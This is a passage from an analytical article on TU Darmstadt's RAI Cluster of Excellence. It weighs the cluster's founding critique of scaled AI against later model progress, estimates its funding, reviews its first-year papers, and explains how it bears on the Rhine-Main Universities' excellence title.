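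In February 2024, the phrase "inability to reason" exaggerated a real weakness. By May 2025 it was hard to defend, because several companies were already selling models trained to work through a problem step by step. These companies included DeepSeek, which Rohrbach praised in the same announcement.

The complaint about common sense is nearly as outdated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the best models still fall well behind people in important areas, but that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover without instructions. This tests, at least narrowly, the ability to cope with the unfamiliar. Kersting's road sign example was a fair criticism of a program that only recognises signs, but a language model that has read the traffic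 rules would presumably identify the sign as strange, just as a driver would.

The applicants' point about the subtleties of context holds up better. Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models tasks from its own daily work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average by the standards the group applies to people. Newer versions came out soon afterwards, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from a single organisation and its own staff graded them, but they are much closer to ordinary work than a mathematical proof is, because no program can check the answers.

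The evidence on resources is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is faster and considerably cheaper to use than the previous version. This is good for customers but shows little about the cost of training, which keeps competitors out. Marra and colleagues advise academics not to compete directly with industry in most cases, because companies have far more data and computing power. The complaint about retraining also still mostly holds, because companies still improve their models by releasing new versions.

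A defender of scaling would say that RAI's founders bet against the approach that worked. They state flatly in the German summary that a brute-force increase in resources "does not repair" AI's faults. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research and large investments, including in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model and the one that uses the most data, and in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Within three and a half years of the draft proposal, models that companies built this way went from doing arithmetic unreliably to proving famous conjectures. If a university did find a better design, the companies could copy it and scale it up too.

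Kersting's writings suggest how he would reply. In 2021 he described the goal as joining neural networks to program logic, much like the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and logical. He used the same comparison in Giessen in November 2025. An AI that writes a proof and has Lean check it fits that description fairly well. Marra and colleagues, who work on such combinations, say that symbolic tools are already central to the leading models, both in use and for feedback during training.

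This reply supports part of the remedy, but not the claim that scaling would fail. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but much of the work of finding a correct one was done by the large neural network, with guidance from Alpöge. That leaves the applicants' argument about cost. Explicit knowledge might let smaller models learn from less data, but Marra and colleagues still describe this as a research hypothesis. It is reasonable for a university to test it, since a cluster with at most 10 million euros a year could not have competed to build the largest models.

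## What the award brought: money, the 2026 start and a second title

RAI will receive well under the maximum of 10 million euros a year. Nearly all of the 70 winners had requested close to that amount, which was more than the budget could cover, so the funders cut every request by about 24 per cent, according to the DFG. A cluster that requested 10 million euros a year will get about 7.6 million.

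All 70 clusters received the same cut, so it did not reflect a judgment of RAI's plans. The funders had made a similar cut in the first round, which gave applicants a good reason to ask for as much as they could this time. The commission could have fully funded about 53 clusters with the same money, but RAI might not have been one of them.

### The size of RAI's award

Neither the DFG nor TU Darmstadt appears to have published how much RAI will receive. The project's entry on the university's website, *RAI*, gives the grant number, the partners and the years, but no amount.

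The closest figure comes from the Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture, which announced in May 2025 that the selected projects would receive "between 6 and 7.5 million euros over a funding period of seven years". The ministry must have meant 6 to 7.5 million a year, or 42 to 52.5 million over the whole period. Read literally, its statement would give each cluster about 1 million a year, but even the smallest permitted request, 3 million a year, would have left 2.3 million after the cut.

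Other ways of estimating the award give similar results:

| Basis of the estimate | Million euros a year | Million euros over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's lower figure | 6.0 | 42 |
| Average request (9.4 million) after the cut | 7.1 | 50 |
| Ministry's upper figure | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| Largest possible request after the cut | 7.6 | 53 |
| Clusters' yearly budget (539 million) divided by 70 | 7.7 | 54 |

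The last estimate is too high, because it exceeds what even the largest request would have yielded. The difference arises because, under the federal-state agreement published by the Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz, the 539 million euros also have to cover phase-out funding for clusters that were not renewed and an allowance that helps university leaders carry out their strategy.

Part of the award pays for overhead, which the budget sets at 22 per cent of a project's direct costs. The applicants must have included this overhead in their requests, since adding it to the reduced awards afterwards would bring the total to about 610 million euros a year. An award of 7.5 million euros would then contain about 6.1 million for the research itself.

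By the ministry's figures, Hesse's 25 per cent share of the award will be 1.5 to 1.9 million euros a year, and the federal share will bring in 31 to 40 million by the end of 2032. Hesse had spent about 7.5 million on preparations explicitly tied to the competition, so this looks like a very good return. However, the state also paid to prepare bids that failed, and some of RAI's money will presumably go to its researchers in other states.

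### The first year

The researchers began advertising jobs about five months after the decision. Niemann (2025), in *PhD Positions in the RAI (Reasonable Artificial Intelligence) Cluster of Excellence*, invited applications on 28 October on behalf of Iryna Gurevych's research group in Darmstadt. On 5 November, a second notice on the same mailing list, *Multiple RA/PhD positions in Reasonable AI at Technical University Darmstadt* (2025), offered doctoral posts in all four labs from 1 January 2026.

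Both notices set a deadline of 16 November. That left six weeks, including Christmas, to choose people and get them to Darmstadt, so some posts were probably still empty when the funding began. Neither notice gives the number of posts, and there seems to be no public count of the cluster's staff.

The cluster's first official guest was Peter Tschentscher, the mayor of Hamburg, who came to Darmstadt on 16 January. The visit took place at the headquarters of hessian.AI, according to Schäfer's *Hamburg's First Mayor Peter Tschentscher Visits the Cluster of Excellence RAI*. According to TU Darmstadt's *Hamburg's First Mayor Tschentscher visits RAI* (2026), Simone Schaub-Meyer and Simon Kiefhaber demonstrated a machine-vision program that detects movement in real time and shows its direction and speed, and let the guests try it. The university called this an initial application of the cluster's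 vision, but RAI was then sixteen days old, so the researchers must have done most of the work with other money.

Both accounts of the visit say RAI trains its models "in a decentralised manner", so the team had evidently kept that part of the plan despite leaving it out of the DFG summary.

In July 2026 two papers that credit the cluster won awards at international conferences. Rohrbach and three colleagues had built VeriTaS, which tests how well AI can check facts in text, images and video. It contains 25,000 real claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged. The researchers plan to add new claims every quarter, so a model is less likely to do well merely because the answers were in its training data.

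The other paper presents FlashSAC, a method for training robots in simulation. It reuses a robot's earlier attempts, which the most common method discards, and it cut the training time for a walking humanoid from hours to minutes. This fits the Active AI lab's aim of learning from less data. But the method also relies on running many simulations in parallel, so the saving in time is clearer than any saving in computing power.

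RAI's funding deserves little credit for either result. The LOEWE and Humboldt professorship programmes also funded VeriTaS. 3AI and hessian.AI helped to pay for FlashSAC, and only two of its 13 authors contributed from Darmstadt. Both papers must also have been submitted well before July, so the cluster was a few months old at most at the time. Neither paper delivers the modular redesign of AI that the applicants promised, though nobody could have expected that in the first year.

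### Whether the second title depended on RAI

The award also counted towards the competition for Universities of Excellence, whose rules the Wissenschaftsrat summarises in *Second Competition Round 2024-2026*. A university needs two clusters to apply alone, but two or three universities can apply as a consortium if they have at least three clusters between them. Each member must have its own cluster or be an applicant in a joint one. A joint cluster normally counts for every university that applied for it.

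TU Darmstadt had exactly two clusters, RAI and its share of The Adaptive Mind (TAM), so it could not have applied alone without RAI. But it never applied alone. The rules allow each university only one application, and on the day RAI won, TU Darmstadt announced that it would apply with Frankfurt and Mainz as the Rhine-Main Universities (RMU).

The three universities had five clusters between them, as the state ministry noted in the Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture's *A premiere*. Besides RAI and TAM, these were a cell biology cluster in Frankfurt, a heart and lung research cluster that Frankfurt shares with Giessen, and a physics cluster in Mainz. The rules make it possible to work out what would have happened if one or both of Darmstadt's bids had failed:

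| Darmstadt's successful bids | Darmstadt alone | The three RMU universities together |
|---|---|---|
| RAI and TAM | eligible | eligible, with five clusters |
| TAM only | not eligible | eligible, with four |
| RAI only | not eligible | eligible, with four |
| Neither | not eligible | not eligible, because Darmstadt has no cluster |

The consortium would therefore have been eligible even without RAI, because TAM was enough. If both bids had failed, Frankfurt and Mainz would still have had three clusters and could have applied as a pair.

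RAI may have helped in other ways. The universities like to point out that each of them leads at least one of the five clusters. *Verwaltungsabkommen zwischen dem Land Hessen*, a Rheinland-Pfalz paper on a planned agreement between the two states about the alliance, makes the same point. The rules do not require each university to lead a cluster, but Darmstadt does so only because of RAI, since Giessen leads TAM. The reviewers also consider a consortium's research record and whether it has enough strong researchers to expand top-level research. A fifth cluster, in a field as prominent as AI, can only have helped, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

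TU Darmstadt's reasons for preferring to apply jointly are less obvious. A single university can receive 10 to 15 million euros a year and a consortium 15 to 28 million. Even the maximum for a consortium, split equally among three members, would give each only 9.3 million, less than the minimum for a single university. But the three universities had been allies since 2015, and Mainz, with one cluster, could not have applied alone. TU Darmstadt may also have thought it had a better chance of winning with partners.

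### The decision of October 2026

The alliance submitted its proposal, RMU-EXCITE, on 12 November 2025, and international reviewers visited in April 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *Rhine-Main Universities successful in the Excellence Strategy*. On 2 October 2026 the Excellence Commission chose the RMU and four of the other ten applicants. The Wissenschaftsrat's *Entscheidungen über neue Exzellenzstandorte getroffen* (2026) lists those four as Freiburg, Jena, Cologne and a consortium of Bochum and Dortmund.

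Having enough clusters did not guarantee success. Giessen and Marburg had announced their own joint bid and were involved in four clusters, including TAM, but are not among the winners.

Funding for the Rhine-Main Universities (RMU) alliance will begin on 1 January 2027. The alliance's announcement describes the amount only as "in the high millions", but Hessen Wissenschaft's *Begehrter Exzellenz-Titel für Universitäten Darmstadt, Frankfurt und Mainz*, on the state ministry's website, puts the total at up to 155 million euros. This presumably covers the seven years from 2027 to 2033, or about 22 million a year. If the universities divided it equally, Darmstadt would get about 7.4 million a year, roughly as much as RAI gets.

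The money is for the universities as institutions, so RAI's researchers can't count on it to supplement their grant. A university with a cluster can also receive a strategy allowance of 1 million euros a year for its first cluster, and smaller sums for any others, if the reviewers find its strategic goals plausible. The allowance ends when the university starts receiving money as a University of Excellence, so TU Darmstadt will have received it for only one year, if it qualified.

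### After 2032

RAI's funding runs until the end of 2032. The cluster may apply for a second seven-year period, in competition with new proposals. If the next round follows the last one's timetable, the DFG will publish its call in December 2029 and the team will have to submit a full proposal around August 2031, when it would have about five and a half years of results to show. After a second period, the researchers could still propose a new cluster in the same field.

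If the renewal fails, RAI can expect no more than two years of phase-out funding. In the 2025 round, clusters that lost their funding were to get 70 per cent of their yearly amount in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. At those rates, RAI would get roughly 4 to 5 million euros and then about 2 million. The money is mainly meant to let doctoral candidates and other early-career researchers finish their work.

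Losing RAI could also put the second title at risk. According to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Funding and Individual Evaluation of the Universities of Excellence*, funding is permanent in principle, but reviewers evaluate every recipient after seven years, and a consortium must again have at least three clusters. The RMU could lose two of its five clusters and still qualify if each university kept a share in at least one. RAI and TAM are both new, so they will face their first renewal in the same round. If both failed and Darmstadt won no new cluster, the three universities could not keep their joint title, however well Frankfurt and Mainz did.

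This has already happened to Konstanz, a University of Excellence. The Wissenschaftsrat (2026) confirmed in March that Konstanz will leave the programme on 1 January 2027 because it no longer has enough clusters. Its departure increased the number of places for newcomers from four to five, and the RMU won one of them.
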